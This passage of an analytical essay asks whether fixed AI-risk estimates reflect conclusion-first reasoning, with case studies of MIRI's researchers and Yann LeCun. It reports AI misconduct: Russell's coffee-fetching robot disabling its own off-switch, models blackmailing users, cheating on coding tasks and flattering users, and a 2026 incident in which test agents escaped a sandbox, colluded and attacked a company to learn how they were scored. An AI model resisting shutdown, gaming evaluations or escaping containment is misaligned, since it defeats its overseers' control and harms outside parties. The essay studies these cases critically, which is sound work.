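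Participants may also have taken "not OK" to mean that most people would object, which they could know without objecting themselves. However, the notes describe a later experiment in which Haidt and Björklund gave people a second mental task to do at the same time. This made people more dumbfounded, but it didn't change their judgements or how easily others could persuade them. If the judgements had depended on reasons people could produce on the spot, making those reasons harder to produce should have changed some of the judgements.

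Royzman's objection matters for anyone who applies the test to a real person. A critic may be certain, and right, that he has refuted someone's argument, but she has no reason to lower her estimate until she agrees with him. Even if she concedes the point in a debate, she may think of a reply later. Ruth's case is unusually clear because she says without prompting that she no longer expects the leap. We should look for a similar statement before we conclude that a real person has given up an argument.

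### Students and forecasters

Most of these experiments tested students' quick judgements on matters they had never thought about, and none tested experts' estimates of the probability of an event decades away. We might hope that specialists who have considered a question for years would be less prone to such mistakes.

In an essay on motivated reasoning and confirmation bias among people who think about AI risk, Seth Herd writes that knowledge and intelligence don't usually reduce bias. They help people correct their mistakes, but also defend them. Herd worked on the brain basis of cognitive biases for a US intelligence research programme between 2011 and 2014, and later moved into AI alignment. He describes a study of political arguments in which the participants with the strongest views and the most knowledge spent 25% to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with, and used most of the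 extra time to find fault.

Herd's main claim is that bias has more influence where there is less direct evidence to correct it. An engineer who badly wants her bridge to be safe will still find out if it sags, but someone who wants to be right about AI catastrophe can go for decades without a comparable correction. In the meantime, that person has to make many judgement calls about which evidence to look at, how much weight to give it, which framework to put it in and which experts to trust. Herd thinks small biases in these judgements will usually push in the same direction and so multiply.

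He illustrates this with a rough calculation. Someone who selects evidence carefully but is attached to her usual way of framing the problem would give about 69% to a belief that deserves 50%. A typical participant in the studies would give it about 86%. He stresses that these figures are uncertain, because he took the sizes of some biases from experiments on other topics, mostly politics, and guessed the rest. The argument that weak feedback leaves mistakes in place is much stronger than the numbers.

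The argument also doesn't favour either side. Herd writes that people may want to look forward to a bright future, or may be attached to a theory, a group, or an image of themselves as someone who can face doom. Wanting to look forward to a bright future favours optimism, attachment to that self-image favours pessimism, and attachment to a theory or a group can favour either.

One of his examples suggests that the framing of an argument could also keep an estimate fixed. Carlsmith's argument tends to give a low figure because its six premises must all hold. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, lists several things that must all go right for humanity to survive, which tends to give a high figure. Herd says that accepting either framing without correcting for it would push his own estimate far towards one end. If Ruth keeps her framing while replacing the arguments inside it, she may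 keep arriving at 30% without meaning to. She would have started from a framing rather than a conclusion, but the effect could be much the same.

Weak feedback makes conclusion-first reasoning more likely, because people who reason this way are rarely proved wrong. But it also makes other people more likely to keep an old estimate by accident, so an unmoved estimate is weaker evidence of conclusion-first reasoning.

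### How much suspicion an unmoved estimate justifies

We can combine these considerations in a likelihood ratio for Ruth's unmoved estimate. All the inputs below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

Suppose that someone who reasons from her conclusion has a 90% chance of keeping her estimate when she loses her main argument, and that anyone else has a 50% chance. The 50% allows for people who have redundant reasons or tacit evidence, people whose bad news happened to balance the good, and people like the students who read about firefighters. It is lower than the 80% used earlier for fixed estimates in general, because most of the people in that case hadn't given up an argument.

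The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8. If we initially thought there was a 30% chance that Ruth reasons from her conclusion, the odds were 3 to 7. Multiplying by 1.8 gives 5.4 to 7, or a probability of about 44%. That is a real increase, but we should still think it more likely than not that she doesn't reason this way.

If perseverance is so common that other people have a 70% chance of keeping their estimates, the ratio falls to about 1.3 and our suspicion rises only to 36%. The starting figure matters even more. With the original ratio of 1.8, an admirer of Ruth who began at 10% should end at 17%, and a critic who began at 60% should end at 73%, so both can update correctly on her record and still be no closer to agreeing about her.

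An estimate that moves is more informative than one that doesn't. On the original figures, a conclusion-first reasoner has a 10% chance of changing her estimate and anyone else has a 50% chance, so a change is five times as likely from someone who isn't reasoning that way. It would lower a 30% suspicion of conclusion-first reasoning to about 8%. The test is therefore better at clearing people than at catching them, at least until they learn that others are applying it and start adjusting their figures for show.

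Repeated observation seems to offer a way to identify conclusion-first reasoners. If someone keeps her estimate through three changes of argument, and each is independent evidence, we can multiply the odds by 1.8 three times. The combined ratio is 5.8, which would raise the probability of conclusion-first reasoning from 30% to 71%.

But the three episodes probably aren't independent. If Ruth's years of meetings taught her what she thinks they did, they would have kept her at 30% when she gave up the leap argument and again when she gave up the competition argument. One lasting body of tacit evidence could explain every episode, but so could one framing or group of trusted colleagues.

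Suppose that half of the people who don't reason from their conclusions have some lasting support of this kind. Those with it keep their estimates 90% of the time, whichever argument they lose, and those without it do so only 10% of the time. As a group, they still keep their estimates 50% of the time after one loss, as before. But the chance that their estimates stay unmoved through three losses is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³, or 36.5%, rather than the 12.5% we would get if the outcomes were independent. For a conclusion-first reasoner the chance is 0.9³, or 72.9%. The ratio is about 2, so our suspicion rises to only 46%.

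| Arguments lost with no change in the estimate | Suspicion if the episodes are independent | Suspicion if one lasting support could explain them all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 44% | 44% |
| 2 | 58% | 46% |
| 3 | 71% | 46% |
| 5 | 89% | 46% |

In the last column, the later episodes add almost nothing. The first one or two losses rule out most people who had no lasting support, and after that we are comparing two kinds of people who both nearly always keep their estimate. Even a hundred changes of argument would leave our suspicion at 46%. Ruth has been through two, so our suspicion of her should be between 46% and 58%, depending on how likely we think it is that a single support explains both episodes.

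Accusations of motivated reasoning face a similar limit. Herd cites a 2025 proof by Little about studies in which researchers can see people's final beliefs but not their starting beliefs, and can only guess at their motives. For any motivated reasoner in such a study, someone with no motive could have started with different beliefs, updated them perfectly and reported the same results. The best evidence of motive therefore comes from experiments that create one. In one experiment Herd describes, researchers asked people to check a rule that, if true, implied they might die early. About half looked for the evidence that could refute it, compared with about 15% of people who had no such reason to hope the rule was false.

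Nobody can randomly assign Ruth a motive, but the two possible explanations for her 30% estimate predict different behaviour when something other than an argument changes. If she learned it from watching companies break their promises, several years of kept promises should lower it. If she started from 30%, she will probably find a reason why those years don't count.

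## Applying the test to high estimates of catastrophe

Real records are messier than Ruth's. The best documented is that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Since 2023, critics have argued that Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger lost part of their case when language models turned out to follow instructions sensibly, but that the three stayed as pessimistic as before.

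### What Yudkowsky and Soares have said about the odds

Yudkowsky did not start out as a pessimist. In an early 2026 discussion of Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), he recalled that the main supporter of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, originally funded it for "charging straight ahead on AI capabilities". In 2001 he realised that alignment might need work of its own, and told the supporter so. MIRI then worked on the technical problem for years. In the early 2020s he announced that he didn't expect anyone to solve it in time, and that MIRI would mostly switch to warning the world.

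His statements since then have been bleak, but few include numbers. In a 2022 post quoted in Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Yudkowsky wrote that, with present techniques, even an AI that almost certainly wouldn't kill literally everyone was "an overly large ask". He argued on a 2023 podcast that AI was "nigh-certain" to end humanity, according to a critic's response, *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. His 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls it "vanishingly unlikely" that a mature AI's preferences will match ours. Barnett, whose own estimate of doom was below 20%, inferred from MIRI's public messages that several people there put the chance of doom this century above 80% unless there was a global pause.

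Soares's earlier statements in this dispute, from 2016 and 2017, are about how hard alignment is, not how likely catastrophe is, so his record is even harder to use than Yudkowsky's.

Yudkowsky's credence has clearly changed over his career, since he went from hurrying to build advanced AI to expecting it to kill everyone. It's less clear whether his credence moved after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. His words before and after sound much the same, but a phrase like "nigh-certain" is too vague to show a modest change. The book's title is also conditional on somebody building superintelligence, so it could stay the same even if his overall p(doom) fell.

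One commenter in the 2026 discussion said MIRI's core views date from around 2005 and haven't changed since. If so, Yudkowsky resembles Carlsmith more than Ruth, because he kept his argument while becoming much more pessimistic about the odds.

### Barnett's argument about specifying values

Barnett distinguished three things that the builders of a safe AI system might have to achieve:

- Specifying human values means producing an explicit function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, in a form that people can consult.
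- Getting a system to understand human values means that it knows what people value, though it might lie about this or stay silent.
- Getting a system to care about human values means that it acts to bring about what people value.

He argued that MIRI's writers used to think it was hard to specify human values, not only to make an AI care about them. In Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a man wishes for his mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. His wish left out most of what he wanted, including that she be unhurt. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI, and the first difficulty he named was that Mickey's instruction left out other things Mickey cares about.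 In 2016, Soares had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".

Barnett thought GPT-4 had made specifying values look much easier. It could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as a person, and usually did what he meant instead of what he literally said. He expected people would soon be able to ask a successor whether an outcome was good, and use its answers as an adequate value function. He didn't claim having this function would make any system care about it, and he said in the comments that he considered inner alignment unsolved. He concluded that MIRI's researchers should probably become somewhat more optimistic about alignment.

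He began by warning that he was not accusing MIRI of predicting that AI would fail to understand human values, but many readers thought he was. A year later he called his wording careless and restated the point. He wrote that many people on LessWrong around 2015 expected an AI system to pursue a subtly wrong goal rigidly to its logical extreme, and that language models mostly don't behave like that.

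### What MIRI's researchers replied

Yudkowsky wrote that he had never, at any time since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He thought the difficulty was in shaping what it prefers. Human values are complex, he argued, so the system's preferences would have to include a lot, and nobody has a reliable way to put anything into them. He compared better predictions of human judgement to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine would need bearings, but improving them is no reason to think anyone can build it. He granted that MIRI hadn't foreseen GPT-4, and said this was why the older essays weren't worded to prevent the misunderstanding. Barnett replied that he had explicitly disowned the claim Yudkowsky was refuting.

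Soares pointed out that he had warned in his own paper's abstract that a machine could understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them. He then tried to reconstruct Barnett's argument, and Barnett said one version came closest. In that version, GPT-4 answers ethical questions without much special effort, which suggests that human values are easier to extract from data than Soares had thought. That would make it easier to choose something worth optimising for, a part of alignment that Soares put at under 20% of the problem.

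But Soares doubted that GPT-4 had achieved much even there. He thought the hard part was finding concepts that remain good when a superintelligence pursues them as hard as it can, and that answering ethical dilemmas as well as a person doesn't accomplish this. Barnett objected that this sets a higher standard than the old essays did, since the man with the wish only needed the genie to know what he himself would judge good. Soares remembered Yudkowsky making the point about powerful optimisation long before, but said he hadn't looked up the passages.

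Bensinger expected preferences to be harder to get right than beliefs. He argued that reality "bites back" against false beliefs because a system that reasons badly about one subject will usually reason badly about others, whereas a system with the wrong preferences can still predict the economy just as well. A critic answered that developers choose what to reward in training, so they can penalise bad behaviour just as heavily as false beliefs. Bensinger replied that a system might behave well in training only because it had worked out that this would serve some other goal.

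Two of the three also made concessions. Bensinger said that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become so good at language before it could match people in general science, and called this "an update to some of our models of AI". Soares agreed that one possible reason for pessimism, that an AI system would have had very little exposure to humanity, doesn't apply to language models, but added that he didn't particularly recall anyone relying on it.

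The argument about caring was on record before the supposed failure, so it passes that check, and MIRI did not invent it to explain away GPT-4. Its 2017 technical agenda says that a system able to work out the intended goals must also "somehow be deliberately constructed to pursue them". Bensinger had already written the essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care* in 2013. Barnett reads that essay differently, as describing a genie that cares too much about the goal its programmers wrote and ignores what they meant, which is a failure to specify.

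How much weight it carried is less clear. Soares has written that he had "long said" that most of the problem is pointing a powerful system at anything at all. In his 2017 talk, however, he gave a lot of attention to choosing the objective, and treated getting it right and getting the system to follow it as separate tasks. An observer in 2017 could reasonably have thought that MIRI considered both very hard.

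MIRI's researchers seem to have kept their main premise while a secondary one became weaker. They therefore lost at most part of their argument, unlike Ruth, who replaced one argument with another.

### How far they should have moved

Suppose that in 2022 someone at MIRI thought humanity would survive advanced AI only if people solved both specifying and caring, and put the chance of solving both at 5%. The table shows two ways he could have reached this figure, and what should happen to it in each case if GPT-4 had completely solved specifying. Barnett didn't claim that it had.

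| View in 2022 | Chance of solving specifying | Chance of solving caring | p(doom) in 2022 | p(doom) with specifying solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring is most of the problem | 55% | 9% | 95% | 91% |
| Both are equally hard | 22% | 22% | 95% | 78% |

The first row roughly matches Soares's remark that choosing what to optimise for is under 20% of the problem, since 55% is a fifth of the way from certainty down to 5% on a logarithmic scale. Someone with that view should have changed their estimate by at most four points, while someone who thought both parts equally hard should have changed it by as much as 17. We could tell which row applies if MIRI had published separate estimates for specifying and caring before GPT-4, but Soares gave his figure only after GPT-4, in reply to Barnett.

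A change in an estimate is even harder to see when the estimate starts so close to certainty. Someone who put the chance of doom at 99% and thought caring was most of the problem should have lowered that only to about 97.5%, and would probably have called doom "nigh-certain" both before and after.

Shorter timelines could have offset the good news. If GPT-4 meant that advanced AI would arrive sooner, there was less time to work out how to make a system care. For p(doom) to stay at 95% with specifying solved, the chance of solving caring would have to fall from 9% to 5% in the first row, and from 22% to 5% in the second. The first drop is easy to believe, but the second would need a lot of explaining.

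Two things weaken the appeal to timelines. First, Yudkowsky had already announced that the technical work wouldn't finish in time, so he can't count the same shortage of time again unless GPT-4 made it worse. Second, the surprise about language could be good news as well as bad. Barnett suspected that MIRI had found specifying human values so daunting partly because it expected AI to understand language only just before AGI, too late to use that ability for alignment. If AI systems understand people while still fairly weak, researchers have some time to use that understanding.

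A commenter in the 2023 thread gave a reason to expect estimates not to move at all. The better a system's model of the world, the easier it is for training to point the system at anything in that model, including the wrong goals. If training has a one in 20 chance of producing the right goal, and every goal becomes ten times easier to point to, the chance is still one in 20. Barnett would have to show that GPT-4 made human values easier to point to compared with the alternatives. The commenter thought language models offered some evidence that plain prediction may be an easier goal to instil than human values.

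Another reply to Barnett was that AI developers could always have phoned a stranger and asked what is good, and that this wouldn't have solved any part of alignment. A language model is more useful than the stranger because developers could build it into the system, with access to all of the system's reasoning, at any speed they needed. But the reply does point to a gap in Barnett's argument, which doesn't explain how to get from a model that gives good answers to a powerful system that acts on them.

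On balance, these estimates should have become more optimistic, though probably not by much. Bensinger and Soares each acknowledged a small shift. Yudkowsky's reply reads as though no shift was warranted, which is defensible only if the difficulty of specifying human values played almost no part in his estimate, or if he thinks something else cancelled the shift.

### The charge that the theory fits everything

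Two years later, Barnett and colleagues made the broader charge that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory implies nothing testable about existing AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that training produces AI systems with strange preferences that nobody can predict, much as evolution produced people who like ice cream. According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares neither anticipated language models nor predicted that such capable systems would be easy to make friendly, and later claimed that their theory had always allowed for it. If they are right, the theory would be degenerating in Lakatos's terms.

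Barnett and colleagues also object to the evidence Yudkowsky and Soares do offer. The book's online appendix lists six kinds of misbehaviour, including Claude Opus 4 blackmailing people, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" and ChatGPT flattering its users. Yudkowsky and Soares write that these look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating, antisemitism and flattery are all distinctly human.

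The most obvious objection to the book is that most AI systems are friendly most of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendliness reveals little about a system's motives when its developers trained it "over and over and over" to say friendly things. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a colleague who brings in homemade cookies of planning to poison the office. The comparison isn't quite fair, because we know a lot about why colleagues bake and very little about why a language model is polite. But it does point to a problem with the reply, because if friendly behaviour is hardly any evidence, Yudkowsky and Soares need to explain why unfriendly behaviour is strong evidence.

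Yudkowsky and Soares can treat misbehaviour as strong evidence and friendliness as weak evidence only if their theory implied that misbehaviour was unlikely at this stage, and the rival theory implied that it was even less likely. Suppose misbehaviour like this had a 90% chance of appearing by 2025 if the alien-drives theory is true, and a 45% chance if AI is easy to make nice. Seeing it doubles the odds in favour of alien drives, but *not* seeing it would have divided them by 5.5. If the chances were instead 10% and 1%, seeing it multiplies the odds by ten, and not seeing it would have cut them by only 9%. But if misbehaviour was that unlikely under their own theory, they can't also say that the list is just what their theory predicts.

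A commenter on LessWrong was fairly sure they wouldn't have changed their minds even if none of the six things on the list had happened. If he is right, the list illustrates their view but isn't part of the basis for it, like the leap in the version of Ruth's story where she relied on tacit evidence.

The theory of "human drives" has a similar weakness. People are kind, cruel, honest and deceitful, so the theory can explain nearly any behaviour after the fact unless its supporters say how often each kind should occur. Human motives wouldn't guarantee safety either. One commenter in 2026 expected a superintelligent human to be dangerous too, because people's preferences differ. Another replied that this is no longer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument and needs its own defence. The second commenter was right by the standard for classifying arguments, because moving from alien drives to dangerous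 human ones changes a central premise.

### Predictions made in advance

Yudkowsky explains the shortage of near-term predictions by saying that the end point of AI development is easier to foresee than the path to it. He and Soares also think the decisive test comes too late to learn from. Engineers can correct an AI system before it is strong enough to defeat humanity, but after that, they argue, a failure is fatal, so whatever engineers have learned must work the first time. When asked about slow progress, they reply that dragons raised in captivity would eventually "look at each other and nod and then roast you", however long they took to grow.

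Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line between before and after. They argue that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range, where people can find and fix problems. They cite OpenAI, which made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them and fixing what went wrong. They wrote this before the incidents of 2026 in which AI agents attacked real organisations. One LessWrong commenter accepted that people are learning to align weak systems, but thought this was irrelevant to the first system that could disempower everyone.

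If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the sharp line, their theory and its rivals may imply much the same about every system before it. Evidence from those systems then has a likelihood ratio close to one and shouldn't change anyone's confidence much in either direction. This answers the complaint about fitting the theory to new observations, but it also means that those observations can't have raised anyone's confidence to "nigh-certain", so that confidence has to come from the theoretical argument. Several commenters in 2026 accepted this and said that an argument about future systems can be sound even if it can't be tested on present ones. That is true, but mistakes are hard to find in an argument that can't be tested this way.

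Yudkowsky foresaw this difficulty in an older exchange about whether better learning would solve such problems. He worried that nobody could settle the disagreement before it was too late. If simple systems went wrong, his opponent could say that more predictive power would fix them, and if they did well, Yudkowsky could say that the tests were too similar to the training.

Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum had apparently credited MIRI with predicting the failures that language models now show. A commenter disputed this in 2026, because researchers knew about similar failures before MIRI existed. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. A prediction gives a theory little extra support if others in the field had already made it and seen it come true.

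MIRI's researchers have made at least one prediction that could turn out to be false. In the 2023 thread, Barnett asked Soares what humans could do that AI models wouldn't manage by, say, 2028. Soares described a model trained only on text from before 1990, or on data that left out MIRI's circle. If asked what superintelligent machines should do, he didn't expect such a model to come up with an idea like having them work out what people would want on reflection. He called this only tangentially a test of the ability that matters, so he could keep his view even if a model passed.

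### The verdict at each step

A commenter who defended MIRI in the 2023 thread came close to appealing to tacit evidence. He said that MIRI's view depends on a set of mental models that are very hard to convey, and that most of its published arguments were attempts to express them through "leaky analogies". He thought that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger would have accepted his summary of their view as readily in 2016 as in 2023. Barnett replied that nobody could prove what they would have said in 2016. The defence deserves some weight because the distinction between understanding and caring does appear in the older texts. It is weaker as a defence of near-certainty, because if even sympathetic readers struggle to reconstruct the models, other people will find them hard to check.

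| Step | Verdict on Yudkowsky and Soares | Where the public record is too thin |
|---|---|---|
| Has the credence stayed fixed? | Not over Yudkowsky's career, but perhaps since about 2022 | Neither has a series of dated figures here for one event under the same conditions |
| Did they lose an argument? | In part: specifying values looks easier, but they still hold the argument about caring | How much weight each part had before GPT-4 |
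| How far should they have moved? | Somewhat towards optimism, by at most about 4 to 17 points from 95% | Separate estimates for specifying and caring, and for the effect of shorter timelines |
| Was the argument they now stress on record earlier? | Yes, by 2013 to 2017 | Whether they already thought it the larger part |
| Do they have tacit evidence? | Possibly | Dated predictions that would distinguish their view from its rivals |
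| Was specifying values the basis of their pessimism? | Probably not the main one | What would have changed their minds, stated in advance |

None of this is good evidence that Yudkowsky or Soares reasons from the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion-first reasoner had a 90% chance of sounding unmoved after GPT-4. Someone who updated perfectly from near-certainty might have had an 85% chance of sounding unmoved too, because the correct update was so small. If we had put the probability of conclusion-first reasoning at 30%, their unchanged tone would then raise it to only 31%. Yudkowsky's reversals in 2001 and the early 2020s count a little in his favour, as he pointed out in 2026 during an argument about whether money influences his views. He said he understood a large personal gift to be partly intended to leave him freer to change his mind.

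The motives of Yudkowsky's critics also came up in the same discussion, because their company, Mechanize, aims to automate all valuable work. Barnett answered that he had been publicly sceptical of AI risk since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start a company, and that social groups influence people's views on these questions far more than money does. If he is right about social groups, both sides have reason to worry about bias, because Yudkowsky has spent decades among people who fear AI and Barnett now works among people building it.

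## Applying the test to low estimates of catastrophe

Yann LeCun has dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as consistently as Yudkowsky and Soares have predicted one. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning. They are now deeply worried about AI, but he isn't. He led AI research at Facebook, later Meta, and has since founded his own company, AMI Labs. In the online thread *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, one commenter wondered whether his lack of worry was "just motivated reasoning" by someone with a great deal to gain from building AI.

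### What LeCun has said since 2016

In a February 2016 Facebook post, quoted in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016), LeCun wrote that an AI apocalypse was "extremely unlikely" and that any risk of one was at least a few decades off. He argued that a machine could take over the world only if its builders made many stupid mistakes at once, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no off switch and no brakes. In a remark he labelled not really serious, he added that people could always build a specialised AI to destroy a malevolent one. A year later, according to *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* (Castellanos, 2017), he still thought human-level AI was decades off and an attack by nefarious robots even less probable.

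LeCun's best-known argument is in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, which he wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador for Scientific American in September 2019. They argue that animals have a survival instinct because they evolved, and that in some species, including ours, intelligence helped individuals dominate others. AI systems did not evolve, so LeCun and Zador see no reason for them to want to dominate anyone. They point out that orangutans are highly intelligent and live mostly alone, and that the females don't seek dominance.

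AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes LeCun calling the fear of a takeover "preposterously ridiculous" that year. In October, Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023) reported his view that intelligent machines would have no reason to compete with people, and that current models were less intelligent than a cat. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained the same year that LeCun's argument was circular. Marcus wrote in *p(doom)* that everyone is trying to build AI that leaves people in charge, and the question is whether they can.

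On 1 October 2026, LeCun was still not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). Eleven days later, he told an event in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction. He said that developing AI under proper safety standards is safer than building jets, that developers can train language models not to give dangerous answers, and that progress is too gradual for an all-powerful AI to appear suddenly, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026).

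None of these statements includes a probability. If the wording has changed at all, it has become more dismissive, but either "extremely unlikely" or "preposterous" could mean 1% or one in a million. A commenter in *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* asked whether LeCun had ever put the risk at zero, or even below 0.1%. The commenter took his view to be that the problem looks manageable in various ways, and that people can reconsider if things start to look bleak.

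It is easier to tell whether he replaced his reasons:

| Reason | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People will design AI safely | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, given proper standards |
| Intelligence brings no drive to dominate | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| A defensive AI could stop a dangerous one | As a joke | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Today's AI is far from human intelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

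LeCun has added reasons and changed which ones he stresses, but he doesn't seem to have given any up. Even the claim about gradual progress isn't new, since he had earlier called a very sudden takeoff "utterly impossible". So the second line of the test, that the person lost the argument, isn't true of him on this record. (The last row is mostly about timing. It matters to safety because LeCun thinks language models will soon hit a dead end, as he told an interviewer for TIME's *Yann LeCun*. If he is right, their misbehaviour may reveal little about whatever comes after them.)

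### The robot that fetches coffee

Someone can lose an argument without admitting it. LeCun's claim about dominance drew a serious objection almost as soon as he published it. Several leading researchers replied when he posted the article on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, described a simple mathematical model of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is some chance that a human will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best policy for getting the coffee is to press the button. The robot has no built-in instinct for survival or power, but it protects itself because it can't fetch coffee once it is off.

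LeCun replied that this would matter only in a world where people were clever enough to build a superintelligent machine and "ridiculously stupid" enough to leave out the safeguards. He gave five reasons not to worry:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself, and people can turn it off.
- Its builders would put safeguards into its objective.
- They would also keep a way to add new safeguards when something unforeseen went wrong.
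- Even a superintelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack.
- A machine designed only to neutralise it would win, given similar computing power.

*Don't Fear the Terminator* mainly argues that machines won't want power, whereas most of these reasons are about what people could do if a machine did act dangerously. But his argument about careful design was on record from 2016, so he didn't invent it to escape Russell's objection. He also kept part of the original argument, maintaining that goals a machine adopts as a means to something else are much weaker than built-in ones.

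Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. Suppose each of the five reasons has a 75% chance of preventing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that all five fail is then 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, which matches Bengio's figure. If one reason turns out to be worthless, the chance of catastrophe rises to 0.4%, and if a second does, to 1.6%. Someone who called catastrophe "extremely unlikely" at 0.1% might well still call it that at 1.6%.

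The reasons aren't independent, though. Building in safeguards, adding new ones and building a defensive machine all require competent, careful developers. Suppose there is a 5% chance that developers are careless, in which case those three protections fail together and only the other two remain. The total is then

0.05 × 0.25² + 0.95 × 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.4%

So a one-in-twenty doubt about the developers has the same effect as losing one of the five reasons completely. Russell's best reply in 2019 challenged this assumption. LeCun had given Facebook as an example of people correcting a bad objective, since it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell answered that Facebook's builders weren't stupid, but had still given the wrong objective to a system that reaches billions of people.

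### What losing a route to safety does

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and John Hawthorne, treats confidence in survival in a similar way. If each of its four ways of surviving has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. If someone then decides that a ban on dangerous research has no chance of working, the chance of destruction doubles to 12.5%.

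Losing a route that had a chance q of working divides the chance of destruction by (1 − q). The more someone relied on a route, the more its loss should raise their estimate. A sceptic could reach 1% by giving each of the four routes about a 68% chance, and losing one should then take him to 3.2%. He could also reach 1% by giving three routes a 50% chance each and the fourth a 92% chance, and losing the fourth should then take him to 12.5%. We would need his separate figures to know how far his estimate should rise, just as we needed MIRI's for specifying and caring.

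The philosopher Leonard Dung proposed a fifth route to survival, in which there are many superintelligent systems and the well-behaved ones restrain the rest. He also argued that any list may leave out ways of surviving, so the method gives only an upper bound on the risk. In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept both points in principle, but doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much, because they think their four routes cover most of the main ways people could survive. A fifth route with a 50% chance of working would lower the estimate from 6.25% to 3.1%.

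This fifth route resembles LeCun's defensive machine, which he first proposed as a joke. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons why it might fail: the systems might fight instead of bargaining, destroying humanity might be easier than protecting it, and making a system safe might also make it weaker. LeCun's claim that specialised machines always beat general ones is an answer to the third reason, but it is a bold one because nobody has built these machines.

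### Arguments that don't bear on the probability

Some popular arguments against worrying about AI catastrophe wouldn't justify a low estimate even if they were sound. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) sets out three of the most common ones as lists of premises. It puts clarity ahead of fidelity to any particular critic, so its lists can't show what LeCun or anyone else relies on.

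The Distraction Argument is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does, such as spreading misinformation and invading privacy. LeCun and Zador used a version of it in 2019. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for it. California's governor, for instance, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. For the test, it matters more that the argument is about what people should focus on, not how likely extinction is. Extinction could be likely even if talk of it is a distraction, so a sceptic has no reason to offer the argument in support of his 1% estimate, or to change the estimate if he gives the argument up.

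The Argument from Human Frailty claims that AI can threaten humanity only through human failings such as recklessness, ignorance or malice. It concludes that because people already have good reasons to guard against those failings, they needn't devote much to superintelligence scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues object that if every possible disaster counts as a human failing, the claim is true but no help in deciding what to do. They also object that people may be unable to overcome their failings well enough. This second objection could make the argument support the opposite conclusion, because catastrophe may not be improbable if it requires only ordinary carelessness.

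The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument supports a low estimate. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, let it run an economy that no longer needed them, give it access to dangerous weapons and fail to switch it off. They could intervene at each point. Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that come after superintelligence are much weaker than they look, since a system better than people at planning and persuasion might get what it needs by manipulating them. Even if people *could* stop a catastrophe, a 1% estimate also requires that they almost certainly would.

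Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, once argued for the last checkpoint by asking whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he seemed to have changed his mind and was describing AI as an existential risk. But he was thinking more of malicious users than of a superintelligence, and his earlier argument about turning the computers off hadn't covered misuse.

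### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It judged that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

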